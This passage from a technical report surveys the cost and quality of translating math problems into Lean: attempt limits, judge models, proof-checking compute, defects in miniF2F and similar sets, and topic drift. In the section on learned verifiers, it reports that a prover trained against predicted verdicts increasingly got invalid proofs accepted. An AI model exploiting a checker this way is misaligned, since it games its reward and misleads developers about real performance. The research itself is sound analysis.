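The formula 1/p assumes that attempts are independent, but some problems are much harder to translate than others. Suppose that half the problems in a collection pass on every second attempt, on average, and the other half never pass. The average pass rate is 25%, so the formula predicts four candidates per accepted problem. But if the developer stops after 100 attempts per problem, the translatable problems need about two candidates each and the others use all 100, so the developer generates about 102 candidates per accepted problem.

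Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CriticLean*, measured how yield changes with the limit. In their pipeline, Kimina-Autoformalizer writes a translation, Lean compiles it, and a judge model they trained for this task compares it with the original problem. After any failure, the formalizer tries again. The table gives their results for 500 problems. The last two columns are calculated from the counts, assuming the pipeline stops working on a problem once a translation passes.

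| Attempt limit | Problems accepted | Prediction for independent attempts | Extra attempts per extra problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 (12.6%) | 12.6% | 8 |
| 5 | 137 (27.4%) | 49.0% | 21–24 |
| 10 | 170 (34.0%) | 74.0% | 51–55 |
| 50 | 229 (45.8%) | 99.9% | 185–224 |
| 100 | 245 (49.0%) | over 99.9% | 798–847 |
| 200 | 264 (52.8%) | over 99.9% | 1,243–1,342 |

With a limit of 200 attempts per problem, the pipeline makes between 51,000 and 56,000 attempts, or about 200 per accepted problem. The 236 problems that never pass account for 47,200 of them. A developer with plenty of source problems can instead move on to a new problem after each failure, which takes only eight attempts per accepted problem. Retrying many times makes sense only if source problems are scarce or the developer especially wants the ones that are hard to translate.

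Retrying until a good judge accepts the translation improves quality. On 50 other problems, human reviewers found 38% of Kimina's first translations correct. The share rose to 54% when the formalizer retried until its output compiled, and to 84% when it retried until the judge also accepted the output. Peng and colleagues used the full pipeline, with a stronger judge as a final filter, to build a collection of 285,957 problems.

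Goedel-Prover's figures also show that repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent. Lin and colleagues had two formalizers each translate every problem eight times. A single translation from the weaker formalizer compiled and passed the judge's check 45.7% of the time. At least one of its eight translations passed both checks for 82.3% of problems, compared with the 99.2% expected if the attempts were independent. About 45,000 of the 928,000 problems got no valid translation from either formalizer.

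Lin and colleagues kept at most one translation per formalizer for each problem. With one attempt per formalizer, they would have had about 1.13 million statements. Eight attempts raised this to 1.64 million, so each extra statement took about 25 extra translations. They also collected four verdicts from the judge on each translation, or up to 59 million verdicts. Their pass rates suggest that the judge also graded translations that didn't compile. Compiling first would have avoided about 17% of the verdicts.

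### Repairing the source

If the source problem is flawed, more attempts can't help, but repairing the problem sometimes can. In *CAM-Bench*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned textbook exercises in optimization and numerical mathematics into 1,000 Lean theorems. Such exercises often rely on notation, algorithms or assumptions from earlier pages. Their pipeline traces these references back through the book, in several steps if necessary, and adds the missing material to the exercise.

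Before any translation into Lean, a language model compared each expanded exercise with the original. It accepted 26.5%, marked 13.6% for revision and put 59.9% on hold. Repairs could include restoring an assumption that the book supported or turning a question into a claim, but not making up a missing definition. After repairs and another review, 54.3% were usable, so each usable exercise required 1.8 source exercises instead of 3.8.

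For these textbooks, most rejections happened before the translation into Lean. A judge model classified 92.5% of the resulting Lean declarations as usable.

### Tokens per translated problem

*FMC* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact count of the tokens used in a whole translation project. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and companies usually charge for models by the token. The project started with 4,798 non-geometry olympiad problems, and DeepSeek-R1 translated each one into Lean five times. If a translation compiled, R1 translated it back into English and compared it with the original problem. If a translation failed, R1 tried again with the error message included.

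The project used 161,037,099 tokens, 86% of them written by the model. It produced accepted translations of 3,922 problems, an average of about 41,000 tokens per accepted problem, including the tokens used on the 876 problems that failed. Many problems had several accepted versions, and the average across all 9,787 Lean statements was about 16,500 tokens.

In a smaller test on 57 problems, translating each problem once, with a retry after failure, gave accepted versions of 34 problems. Translating each problem five times gave accepted versions of 52, compared with about 56 if the attempts had been independent. When the retries didn't include error messages, five translations gave accepted versions of only 46.

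A model with a higher pass rate can still use more tokens per accepted translation. On 100 problems that included geometry, R1 used an average of 10,784 tokens per problem at the translation stage, compared with 1,722 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R1 judged both sets and accepted 43 of its own translations and 22 of Claude's. That is about 25,000 tokens per accepted translation for R1 and 7,800 for Claude. The price of a token differs between models, so these counts don't directly give the difference in cost.

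A judge's mistakes also raise the number of tokens needed for each faithful problem. In a test that included geometry, only 69.8% of the translations that R1 accepted were consistent with the original problems. If the same share applied to the finished collection, each faithful problem would take about 59,000 tokens, not 41,000.

### Writing proofs and checking them

A developer who also wants proofs faces a much larger computation. In a full round of expert iteration, Lin and colleagues had their prover write 16 proofs for each of 1.78 million statements, or about 28.5 million proofs. Writing them took 64 H100s, which are Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) for running AI models, about 6 hours. Checking them in Lean took 8,000 ordinary processors (CPUs) 10 hours. The average checking time was

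$$\frac{8{,}000 \times 10 \times 3{,}600}{28{,}500{,}000} \approx 10 \text{ CPU-seconds per proof}.$$

The round used 384 GPU-hours for writing and 80,000 CPU-hours for checking. Checking took about 208 times as many hours, but a GPU-hour costs much more than a CPU-hour, so checking costs more only if the price of a GPU-hour is less than 208 times that of a CPU-hour. At hypothetical prices of $2.50 per GPU-hour and 4 cents per CPU-hour, writing would cost $960 and checking $3,200, for a total of less than a quarter of a cent per statement. Training the next prover took only 48 GPU-hours for each pass through the data.

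Later rounds use much more computing time for each new proof. One round near the end of the project raised the number of solved translations from 915,700 to 928,200. If that round used another 80,000 CPU-hours, each newly solved problem took more than six CPU-hours of checking. Searching for refutations in parallel would save some of this time.

### Faster checkers and slower proofs

Loading Mathlib takes up much of the time in a short check, so developers now load it once and reuse it. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this saves about 10 seconds per check. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 5,000 proofs of competition problems, on a machine with eight virtual processors. The machine checked 1.03 proofs per second when it started Lean afresh for each proof. The paper's own system, with Mathlib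 already loaded, checked 2.09 per second, or about 4 CPU-seconds per proof. Both methods gave the same verdict on every proof.

Stricter proof checking takes longer. AXLE's verification tool, which rejects proofs that contain `sorry`, add an axiom or prove a weaker theorem than the developer asked for, takes a median of about 1 second. Comparator, which also rechecks the definitions and theorems that the proof relies on, takes a median of 96 seconds. The two tools gave the same result in all 938 cases where Comparator finished within ten minutes, so the fast check seems sufficient for ordinary training. However, someone can deliberately write an invalid proof that only the slower tools catch.

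However, cheaper checks don't guarantee a lower total cost, because some newer provers write proofs that take much longer to check. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) ran 64 copies of Lean in parallel with Mathlib already loaded. Each proof took about 11 seconds of one copy's time for a public collection of proofs, and about 77 seconds for the output of three recent provers. The two tests used different machines and time limits, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Lin and colleagues had already found that one form of further training made their prover's proofs 63% longer and filled them with unnecessary tactics.

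A time limit saves computation but can discard correct proofs. During training, Milikic and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per proof. When they rechecked 870 proofs that had run out of time, allowing ten minutes each, Lean finished checking 797, and 58.1% of those were valid. Even with the 60-second limit, checking took about 40% of each training step. Running 96 copies of Lean instead of 64 raised the speed by less than 1%, because the whole batch had to wait for its slowest proofs.

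Milikic and colleagues trained language models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof. When their system used these predictions for proofs that Lean hadn't finished checking, training steps became 31% shorter and the resulting prover was almost as good. But the predictions became less reliable as the prover trained against them. The system accepted 17.8% of invalid proofs early in training and 28.9% by the end, so a developer still needs to check a proof with Lean before adding it to a collection.

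### Compiling a very large proof

Proofs outside training sets can take far more computing resources to check. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents took about eleven days to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Buzzard writes on Xena that his own machine quickly ran out of memory compiling it. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, which compiled the code.

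Before trying to prove a statement, the agents usually had other agents check that it was true as written. This saved effort by catching several false statements early, and the same check works for training sets.

### Proof search by agents

Proof search has become more successful, but it doesn't necessarily take less computation. Long and colleagues gave several general-purpose models 32 attempts at each of their 778 Lean files, some of which contained more than one theorem. The models used an average of 260,000 to 700,000 tokens per file, and the best of them completed 19.67% of the files. GPT-5.4 completed 11.70% in this test and 44.00% as an agent that could read Lean's errors and revise its proof, but the agent used about 1.96 million tokens per file.

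Each completed file took about 4.5 million tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as FMC used per accepted translation. The two projects used different models and problems, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but a developer who needs proofs should expect them to use most of the tokens. The difference is larger for harder problems, because failed searches tend to run up to the limit.

Small models can keep costs low for easier material. *TheoremForge* (Tao and Xu, 2026) reports an average cost of $0.481 per successful run, which includes translating a problem and proving it. Tao and Xu used Gemini-3-Flash and obtained verified proofs for 12.6% of their 2,000 problems. They also saved useful pieces from failed runs, such as correct proofs of intermediate steps, which gave them 1.6 times as much training data for proof writing as the complete successes alone.

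### The cost of human work

Agents now compete with people on price for large formalization projects. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) describes a week-long project in which Claude 4.5 Opus agents formalized 340 definitions and theorems from a textbook, with proofs, for about $100,000, or about $294 each. Its researchers say this matches or undercuts the cost of a team of human experts. *Beyond the Library* (2026) covers seven research papers, and its researchers spent about $1,200 on subscriptions over six months. The total would be different under usage-based pricing, because subscriptions charge a flat monthly fee.

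No mechanical test can check the meaning of a statement, and the cost of checking it has not fallen in the same way. Peng and colleagues estimate that expert labels for their 500-item test of judges cost tens to hundreds of dollars per item. Even the hypothetical two-minute reading at $2 would cost four times as much as one of Tao and Xu's successful runs.

Training a judge lets developers spread the cost of human work over many problems. Peng and colleagues trained theirs partly on 4,000 examples with expert comments. If each example cost $20, the total would be $80,000, or 28 cents for each problem in their collection. Running a judge is also cheap compared with paying an expert, though the judge rejects some good problems by mistake.

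A developer can also pay experts to read only a sample. At $2 per statement, reading 1,000 out of a million costs $2,000 instead of $2 million. If 10% of the statements are bad, the sample will usually estimate that rate to within two percentage points. But the experts will find only about 100 of the 100,000 bad statements, and the rest will stay in the training set.

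## What defective problems do to a prover's training and test scores

The harm done by bad statements left in a training set depends on the defect. A prover learns nothing from a false statement it can't refute, but it may get an easy reward from a vacuous one.

### One round of training

A hypothetical batch of 1,000 translated statements, with invented success rates, shows the difference. As in Goedel-Prover, the prover attempts each statement 16 times, and the developers keep one checked proof of each statement it solves. They don't search for refutations.

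| Statements | Number | Share solved | Proofs kept | Left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 700 | 40% | 280 | 420 |
| False | 100 | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Vacuous | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Weaker than the original | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30 |
| Harmlessly altered | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 41% | 410 | 590 |

The false statements take 1,600 of the 16,000 attempts and produce no training data. They make up 10% of the batch but 17% of the statements left unsolved. If the developers retry only unsolved statements, their share keeps growing as the prover improves.

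Vacuous and weakened statements make up 15% of the batch but supply 27% of the proofs, because they are easier to prove. Expert iteration trains on those proofs, so it gives these statements more weight in training than they had in the batch.

When a statement is vacuous, training rewards the prover for finding the contradiction in its hypotheses. In the tea-club theorem, this replaces the intended counting argument. The reasoning is valid, but it doesn't help on sound problems, whose hypotheses are consistent. The main harm is probably the missed practice in counting, though a prover trained on many such statements might also waste attempts looking for contradictions in sound problems.

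A weakened statement rewards a proof of only part of the problem. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, discuss a competition problem about nonnegative integers a, m and c that add up to 12. The task is to show that the maximum of amc + am + mc + ac is 112. With a different name, miniF2F's version is:

```lean
theorem max_is_112 (a m c : ℕ) (h : a + m + c = 12) :
    a * m * c + a * m + m * c + a * c ≤ 112 := by
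  sorry
```

The translation requires a proof that the expression never exceeds 112, but not that it reaches 112. The missing part is easy, since a = m = c = 4 gives 64 + 48 = 112, so a prover still has to do most of the exercise. But a wrong answer could go unnoticed, because the weaker statement would still be provable with 120 in place of 112.

Omitting part of a problem can make it easier for a prover to solve. A 1983 olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle, and for the cases where equality holds. The miniF2F version omits the question about equality. When Ospanov and colleagues restored it, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B could no longer solve the problem.

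Other changes leave a good exercise. In one multiple-choice problem, the second and fourth terms of a geometric sequence are 2 and 6, and the solver must pick which of five numbers could be the first term. The Lean version requires a proof that the first term is either $2/\sqrt{3}$ or $-2/\sqrt{3}$. This statement differs from the original question, but it is true and proving it takes the same algebra.

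It isn't always clear whether a change is harmless. Another problem asks for the distance between the two points where the curve $y = x^2$ meets the line $x + y = 1$. The miniF2F version gives the points coordinates $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, states the equations they satisfy, and asks for the distance. Ospanov and colleagues class this as excessively simplified because it removes the geometry. But a student would probably start with the same equations, and the remaining algebra is a reasonable exercise for a prover.

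### The case for tolerating mistranslations

*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind used a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million English problems into Lean for its prover, AlphaProof. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each statement, and its language model trained on each verified proof. Over several weeks, it trained by proving or disproving millions of problems. At the 2024 olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved.

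This method suggests an argument that mistranslation matters little for training, though Google DeepMind doesn't make it in its post. The prover can learn from proving any true statement or refuting any false one, since the reasoning is valid either way. It needs plenty of problems of suitable difficulty, but they don't have to be the ones in the textbook.

During the olympiad, AlphaProof generated variations of the contest problems and learned from proofs of those variations until it found a full solution. An accidental mistranslation can also serve as a variation.

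People translated the contest problems themselves into Lean by hand, because a proof of a mistranslated problem would have earned no points. A developer can reasonably accept looser translations for training than for testing.

DeepSeek-Prover and the Isabelle prover built by Yuhuai Wu and colleagues both learned from collections with many faulty translations. Such translations can therefore be useful, but these results don't show whether the provers would have learned more from better ones.

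### Limits of the argument

The argument assumes that the prover will either prove or disprove each statement. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) use the same format to test AI systems on 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by Paul Erdős. A system may prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a usable task. They note one exception, a conjecture that Lean's axioms can't settle.

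For a training set, the cost of searching is a bigger limitation. With a budget of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another. Its other 66 attempts used the whole budget without finding a proof or a disproof. Those were famous problems, but a weak prover can also use up its budget on a false exercise without disproving it.

A prover can also learn more from some refutations than from others. The conjecture that Astra disproved concerns infinite graphs in which every small part is nearly bipartite, meaning that its points can almost be split into two groups with no lines inside either group. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours. The disproof shows that three colours are enough under a strict enough condition. Refuting a mistranslation is usually much easier. The midpoint problem in CombiBench, for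 example, fails if all 997 points are in the same place. A prover might learn to test extreme cases from a few such examples, but thousands of them would add little.

A mistranslated collection can also train a prover on a different mix of problems than its developers intended. For example, they might collect olympiad problems to teach multi-step arguments, but the prover might mostly solve versions missing a condition or half the question. Every proof would be valid and the number of solved problems would rise, but the prover would get less practice with olympiad problems than that number suggests.

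### Comparing filtered and unfiltered training sets

To measure these effects, researchers would need to train identical provers on filtered and unfiltered statements, with the same amount of computation, and test them on problems that experts had checked. They would also need to train a third prover on a random subset of the unfiltered statements, equal in size to the filtered set, to separate the effect of cleaner problems from the effect of having fewer. Filtering can also change the variety of the problems, so researchers would have to measure that separately.

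The size of the set matters because filters discard many good statements. Guo and colleagues tested two judge models on correct Lean statements and on subtly altered copies. Requiring both judges to agree let through 5.8% of the altered statements, compared with 8.3% and 9.5% for each judge alone, but it rejected 40.3% of the correct statements.

At those rates, a set of 1,000 statements with 200 subtle errors would shrink to 489 statements with 12 errors. The error rate would fall from 20% to 2.4%, but the filter would also discard 323 good problems. The smaller set is probably better if English problems are plentiful, because the developer can translate more. If they are scarce, the prover might learn more from the larger set despite its errors.

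The following experiments don't settle how defective problems affect a prover's training. Guo and colleagues released about 750,000 filtered statements, but their main experiments evaluate the formalizer that wrote the statements, not a prover trained on them. Pu and colleagues compared training sets of 100,000 examples each, using the same starting model, but they trained formalizers on these sets and measured the quality of the translations.

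*Mathesis* (2025) comes closer because it measures how often provers succeed, but it changes the formalizer only at test time. With 32 attempts per problem, its prover solved 64.3% of the miniF2F test problems when its own formalizer translated them, 59.4% with Kimina-Autoformalizer, and 34.8% with the weakest formalizer. Better translations therefore help a finished prover solve problems stated in English. Translation mistakes might do less harm during training, because a prover can still learn from a theorem that doesn't match the original problem.

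### Corrected test problems

Defects measurably damage test scores. Ospanov and colleagues imagined a system entering a competition of the 488 problems in miniF2F. It would read each problem in English, translate it into Lean and prove the result, receiving credit only if the theorem matched the original problem. The best published scores on miniF2F were 97% for a formalizer and 69% for a prover. If those figures were right and the failures were independent, the combined system would solve about 67% of the problems. The actual result was about 36%, according to the paper's abstract.

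Part of the gap comes from the 97%, for which a language model judged translations by the formalizer Herald. Lean experts who checked Herald's work found about 66% correct. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 97% counts a problem as translated if the judge accepts any of 128 attempts, while the experts checked only the first attempt that compiled. Having so many attempts also gives the judge more chances to accept a bad translation by mistake.

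The other main cause is defects in miniF2F itself. Ospanov and colleagues found mismatches between the English and Lean versions of more than half the problems, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. They classed 88 problems as simplified and 81 as excessively simplified. Another 16 were unprovable as written.

In one of the unprovable problems, the goal is to show that if $\sqrt[3]{r} + 1/\sqrt[3]{r} = 3$, then $r^3 + 1/r^3 = 5778$. This is true with the usual cube root. But the Lean version uses `r ^ (1/3 : ℝ)` for the root, and for negative $r$, this power equals $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt[3]{|r|}$ in Mathlib. Let $t = (3+\sqrt{5})/2$, so that $t + 1/t = 3$. If $r = -8t^3$, Lean's "cube root" of $r$ is $t$, and the hypothesis holds. But $r^3 + 1/r^3$ is negative, so it can't be 5778. After Ospanov and colleagues corrected the statement, Kimina's prover solved it.

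They produced two corrected versions of miniF2F. In the simpler one, the English and Lean match, and both include the answer wherever the original Lean did. The competition version restores the wording of the original contests, so a system often has to find the answer or choose it from a list. With Kimina-Autoformalizer doing the translation, the percentages of the 244 test problems solved with credit were:

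| Prover | Original miniF2F | Corrected, simpler | Corrected, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 24.2% | 41.8% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 27.9% | 47.5% | 44.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 35.2% | 58.6% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 40.2% | 60.2% | 52.5% |
| Goedel-V2-7B | 49.2% | 69.7% | 61.5% |

The abstract describes an improvement from 40% to 70%, but the two figures appear to belong to different provers. Goedel-V2, the best of the five, improved from 49.2% to 69.7%.

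This increase came from a rise in the share of Goedel-V2's proofs that earned credit, from 63% to 94%, and not from proving more theorems. If excessively simplified theorems also count, its score fell from 77.5% on the original set to 74.2% on the simpler corrected one. Correcting the English made it much more likely that a proved theorem was the one the problem asked for. Adding the answers to the English also helped, because a formal statement that contains the answer then counts as a match.

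Provers tested directly on the Lean statements did worse after the corrections. Goedel-V2 fell from 82.0% to 74.2% on the simpler version and 72.5% on the competition version. The biggest drops were on problems that miniF2F had oversimplified. On 36 such problems from the validation half of the set, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL went from 26 solved to 7, and Goedel-V2 from 31 to 19. These drops show how many successes on the original set depended on the simplifications. The corrected problems are harder, so the drops don't show that training on simplified problems had made the provers weak.

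False statements lower scores instead. Thirteen of the 244 test problems were unprovable, so no prover could score above 94.7% on the original version. After the corrections, Goedel-V2 solved eight of the thirteen, whereas the better of two provers in the audit's test of 20 corrected problems solved only three.

The corrections also raised doubts about the formalizers' scores. With one attempt per problem, human experts accepted 88.1% of Kimina-Autoformalizer's translations of the original test problems, but only 79.5% of those for the simpler corrected version. The acceptance rate for the general-purpose model o4-mini rose from 46.3% to 51.6%. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that the specialized formalizers had seen some of miniF2F during training.

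### Erdős Problem 124

In November 2025, Aristotle proved a version of an open Erdős problem. The proof was correct, but that version was easier than the one Erdős had originally posed with three colleagues.

The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers $d_1, \ldots, d_r$, all at least 3, such that

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1} + \cdots + \frac{1}{d_r-1} \ge 1.$$

For example, 3, 4 and 7 give 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in its library of formal conjectures, gives two versions in Lean. The easier version allows all powers, including $d^0 = 1$ for each base. The harder version allows only $d^k$ and higher powers, for a given k of at least 1, and requires that the bases have no common divisor greater than 1. The page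 credits Aristotle with only the easier version.

The easier version follows from a known result, Brown's criterion, as the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in a comment quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. The criterion applies to an infinite list of positive whole numbers in increasing order, with repeats allowed. If each number is at most 1 more than the sum of those before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list.

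To apply it, list the powers of all the bases together, and let x be any number in the list. For each base d, the powers before x are $1, d, \ldots, d^{m-1}$ for some m, and the next power, $d^m$, is at least x. The sum of these earlier powers is

$$\frac{d^m-1}{d-1} \ge \frac{x-1}{d-1}.$$

Adding this up over all the bases gives a total of at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x is at most 1 more than the sum of the numbers before it, as Brown's criterion requires. The argument covers every positive whole number, not just large ones.

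This argument fails at the first number in the harder version, which removes the 1s. With bases 3, 4 and 7, that number is 3, which is more than 1 above the empty sum, 0.

In Nguyễn's thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), on the Lean community's chat site, the mathematician Thomas Bloom confirmed that the Lean statement matched a problem Erdős had asked in two collections in 1997, so the mistake didn't come from translating English into Lean. The harder version appeared in a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with Burr, Graham and Li. Bloom speculated that Erdős meant to ask it again in 1997 but wrote it down wrongly. Comparing the Lean statement with the 1997 text would not have revealed the mistake.

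### Easy proofs as a warning

The ease of the proof revealed the problem. In the thread, Buzzard first said that someone who knew the problem should check the statement, then pointed out that the proof was very short. If experts have failed to solve a problem for decades and a machine finds a short proof, one likely explanation is that the statement is missing a condition.

An easy proof can have explanations other than a misstated problem. Bloom doubted that anyone had seriously tried to solve the 1997 version. Another participant, James Hanson, objected that there is no theorem that interesting mathematics must have long proofs. An easy proof is therefore a reason to reread the statement, but not enough evidence to discard it.

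A larger experiment suggests rereading is often worthwhile. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. The agent wrote its solutions in ordinary language, not Lean. Of the 200 solutions that human reviewers could definitely mark right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 solved the intended problem. The other 50 solved a misreading or a flawed statement, often trivially. Most of the misreadings came from ambiguous technical terms, because the agent hadn't received the problem website's definitions.

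Those 50 were 79% of the correct solutions, although misstated problems were probably a much smaller share of the original 700. The intended problems were so hard that the agent solved few of them, so most of its correct solutions were to the easier, misstated ones. The same thing can happen in expert iteration if a prover attempts problems far beyond its ability. A solved problem is more likely to be defective when the intended problems are harder.

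A developer can use unexpectedly short proofs to find bad training problems with little extra work, because the prover has already produced the proofs. If the prover solves an olympiad problem in one or two lines, the developer can check whether the problem's hypotheses are contradictory and then have a judge or an expert reread it. Joseph Myers made a similar suggestion in the thread for Google DeepMind's library of conjectures. He proposed running an AI system on all the conjectures and reporting the misstated ones it exposes along with its successes and failures.

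This check would catch the tea-club theorem, but probably not the maximum problem, whose weaker version is still nearly as hard as the original. It also becomes less informative as provers improve, because a strong prover may find short proofs of correctly stated olympiad problems.

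## How generated problems drift toward familiar kinds

Every statement in a training set can be true, consistent and faithful, and the set can still be a poor one because most of its problems are alike. Quesnel and Sileo's fifth objection blames language models, which learned from human text and so favour familiar structures. A model's preferences are only one of four possible causes:

- The source collection may be lopsided to begin with. Perfect translations of a forum full of inequalities are just as full of inequalities.
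- A model may prefer common phrasings and definitions, even when the source is varied.
- Filters discard problems that are hard to translate or prove, and some fields have more of these than others.
- Developers often train the next model on the problems that survived, which carries any imbalance into the next round.

### How an imbalance grows

Suppose a model writes 1,000 algebra problems and 1,000 combinatorics problems, and 80% of the algebra problems and 50% of the combinatorics problems pass the checks. The developers train the model on the problems that passed, and its next 2,000 problems have the same mix of topics as that training set.

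| Round | Algebra written | Combinatorics written | Algebra kept | Combinatorics kept | Combinatorics as a share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 38% |
| 2 | 1,231 | 769 | 985 | 385 | 28% |
| 3 | 1,438 | 562 | 1,151 | 281 | 20% |
| 4 | 1,608 | 392 | 1,286 | 196 | 13% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of algebra to combinatorics by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so after n rounds the ratio is $1.6^n$. The pass rates are fixed in this example, but in practice they would probably move further apart, because the model gets more and more practice at algebra.

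Developers can limit this drift by translating the same 2,000 English problems in every round instead of having the model invent new ones. If the pass rates also stay the same, combinatorics stays at 38%. They could also set a quota and keep 500 problems from each topic. This would restore the balance, but it would discard 300 good algebra problems and protect only the topics that someone has labeled.

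### Topics in two large collections

*CriticLean* compares its collection of 285,957 problems, FineLeanCorpus, with an older one, Lean Workbook, whose 140,000 problems were translated mainly from the forum Art of Problem Solving. A language model labelled the topics and difficulty of both collections. The paper describes Lean Workbook as "highly skewed" and FineLeanCorpus as "balanced", and attributes the difference to gathering problems from many sources.

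Their own counts for FineLeanCorpus look less balanced:

| Topic | Problems |
|---|---|
| Inequalities in algebra | 75,339 |
| Polynomials | 32,424 |
| Functional equations | 30,178 |
| Divisibility | 21,160 |
| Definite integrals | 15,165 |
| Triangles | 7,243 |
| Pigeonhole principle | 1,377 |
| Graph theory (general) | 42 |

The counts for the 50 most common topics add up to about 406,000, so some problems must have more than one label. About 26% of the problems are inequalities. The paper lists graph theory among the topics it expanded, but the collection would give a prover only a few dozen training problems like the one about the ladies' tea club.

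The collection draws on twelve sources, but 70% of its problems come from one set taken from Art of Problem Solving, the forum that also supplied Lean Workbook's problems. Selecting hard problems doesn't increase variety, since the share of inequalities rises to 35% among the 36,033 problems with a difficulty rating above 5.

This comparison shows that the collections are skewed, but a biased translator may not be the cause. The counts include only problems that remained after translation and filtering, and the paper gives no matching counts for the English problems. The forum may have few graph theory problems, or the pipeline may have failed on most of them.

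The mix of topics in a prover's training data seems to affect which problems it can solve. When Lin and colleagues added Mathlib's theorems to Goedel-Prover's training data, its score on the undergraduate problems in ProofNet rose from 13.3% to 15.6%, while its score on miniF2F's competition problems fell from 56.6% to 54.1%. These changes are small, about four and six problems respectively, but across many versions of the prover, those that did better on ProofNet tended to do worse on miniF2F.

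### Two formalizers with different styles

Lin and colleagues also tested whether variety in the way statements are written helps. They trained one formalizer on Lean Workbook and another on translations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then trained provers on the output of each formalizer and on both together:

| Statements used | miniF2F | ProofNet | Held-out translated problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
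| Lean Workbook style | 56.5% | 13.8% | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude style | 56.2% | 15.2% | 60.0% | 43.8% |
| Both | 57.6% | 15.2% | 61.2% | 44.7% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that mixing styles helps. The prover trained on both styles solved about three more problems than the better single-style prover on each of two tests, and no more on ProofNet. But the two formalizers together produced roughly twice as many statements as either alone, and the researchers don't report matching the sizes of the training sets. In a separate experiment, they found that training on more statements makes a better prover, so size alone might explain the gain. A fairer test would compare a prover trained on two translations of each problem by one formalizer with a prover trained on one translation by each.

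They also give two examples in which the prover solved one formalizer's version of a problem but failed all 16 attempts at the other's. They attribute this to style, but both of the failed statements are false. One problem says that if $\log_{10} x$ is a negative real number, then 0 < x < 1. The failed version is, in substance:

```lean
theorem log_example (x a : ℝ) (h : Real.logb 10 x = a) (ha : a < 0) :
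    0 < x ∧ x < 1 := by
  sorry
```

Mathlib defines the logarithm of a negative number as the logarithm of its absolute value. If x = −1/10, then a = −1 and both hypotheses hold, but x is not positive.

The other problem is to prove that if $2^{|x|} + 3x^2 + ax + 1$ is an even function, then a = 0. The failed version mentions `a` in a hypothesis before declaring it. With `autoImplicit` on, Lean treats the earlier `a` as a separate variable. The hypotheses then don't constrain the `a` in the conclusion, which could be 1. A prover's failure on one version of a problem can therefore look like sensitivity to style when a mistranslation caused it.

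### Filters and repeated training

Some filters exclude whole fields openly. StepFun-Formalizer, for example, dropped geometry and combinatorics before translation. Other filters exclude problems indirectly. In CriticLean's pipeline, moving on to a new problem after each failure takes far fewer attempts per accepted problem than retrying, but it fills the collection with problems that are easy to translate.

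Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, warn that discarding a question after one failed attempt risks a bias toward simpler problems. They cite earlier work for this claim and don't test it directly. Their system translates solutions to mathematics questions into Lean, step by step, and revises any translation that fails to run. With up to five rounds, the share of translations that ran rose from 60% to 87%. Their average length grew from 731 tokens in the first round to 1,343 in the fifth, which the researchers take as a sign that retrying lets in more complicated reasoning. That fits the warning, though repairs may also make a translation longer.

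As the tests in *Beyond Compilation* showed, a judge can narrow the range of styles as well.

Repeated training also seems to narrow the range of proofs a prover writes. After one form of reinforcement learning, Goedel-Prover's score on miniF2F rose from 57.5% to 60.5% with 32 attempts per problem, but only from 62.7% to 63.1% with 3,200 attempts. Lin and colleagues suggest that the training made its proofs less varied, so extra attempts were less likely to produce something new.

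### Inventing problems instead of translating them

A conjecturer is a model that invents theorems for a prover to attempt. It doesn't need an English source, so its statements can't misrepresent an original, but its topics can drift because no collection of source problems fixes them.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) presents Minimo, a system that starts with only the axioms of a subject. One language model, which starts with random parameters, writes the conjectures and guides the search for proofs. As the model writes a conjecture, the software allows only symbols that keep it well-formed. The conjecture can still be false, and at first the search proved only 10–20% of the conjectures.

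After each round, Minimo measures how likely the current prover was to choose the steps of each proof it found. It labels the least likely 10% of the proofs "hard", the most likely 50% "trivial" and the rest "easy". The model trains on the theorems with these labels and learns to write conjectures of a requested difficulty. As the prover improves, a theorem has to be more difficult to count as hard.

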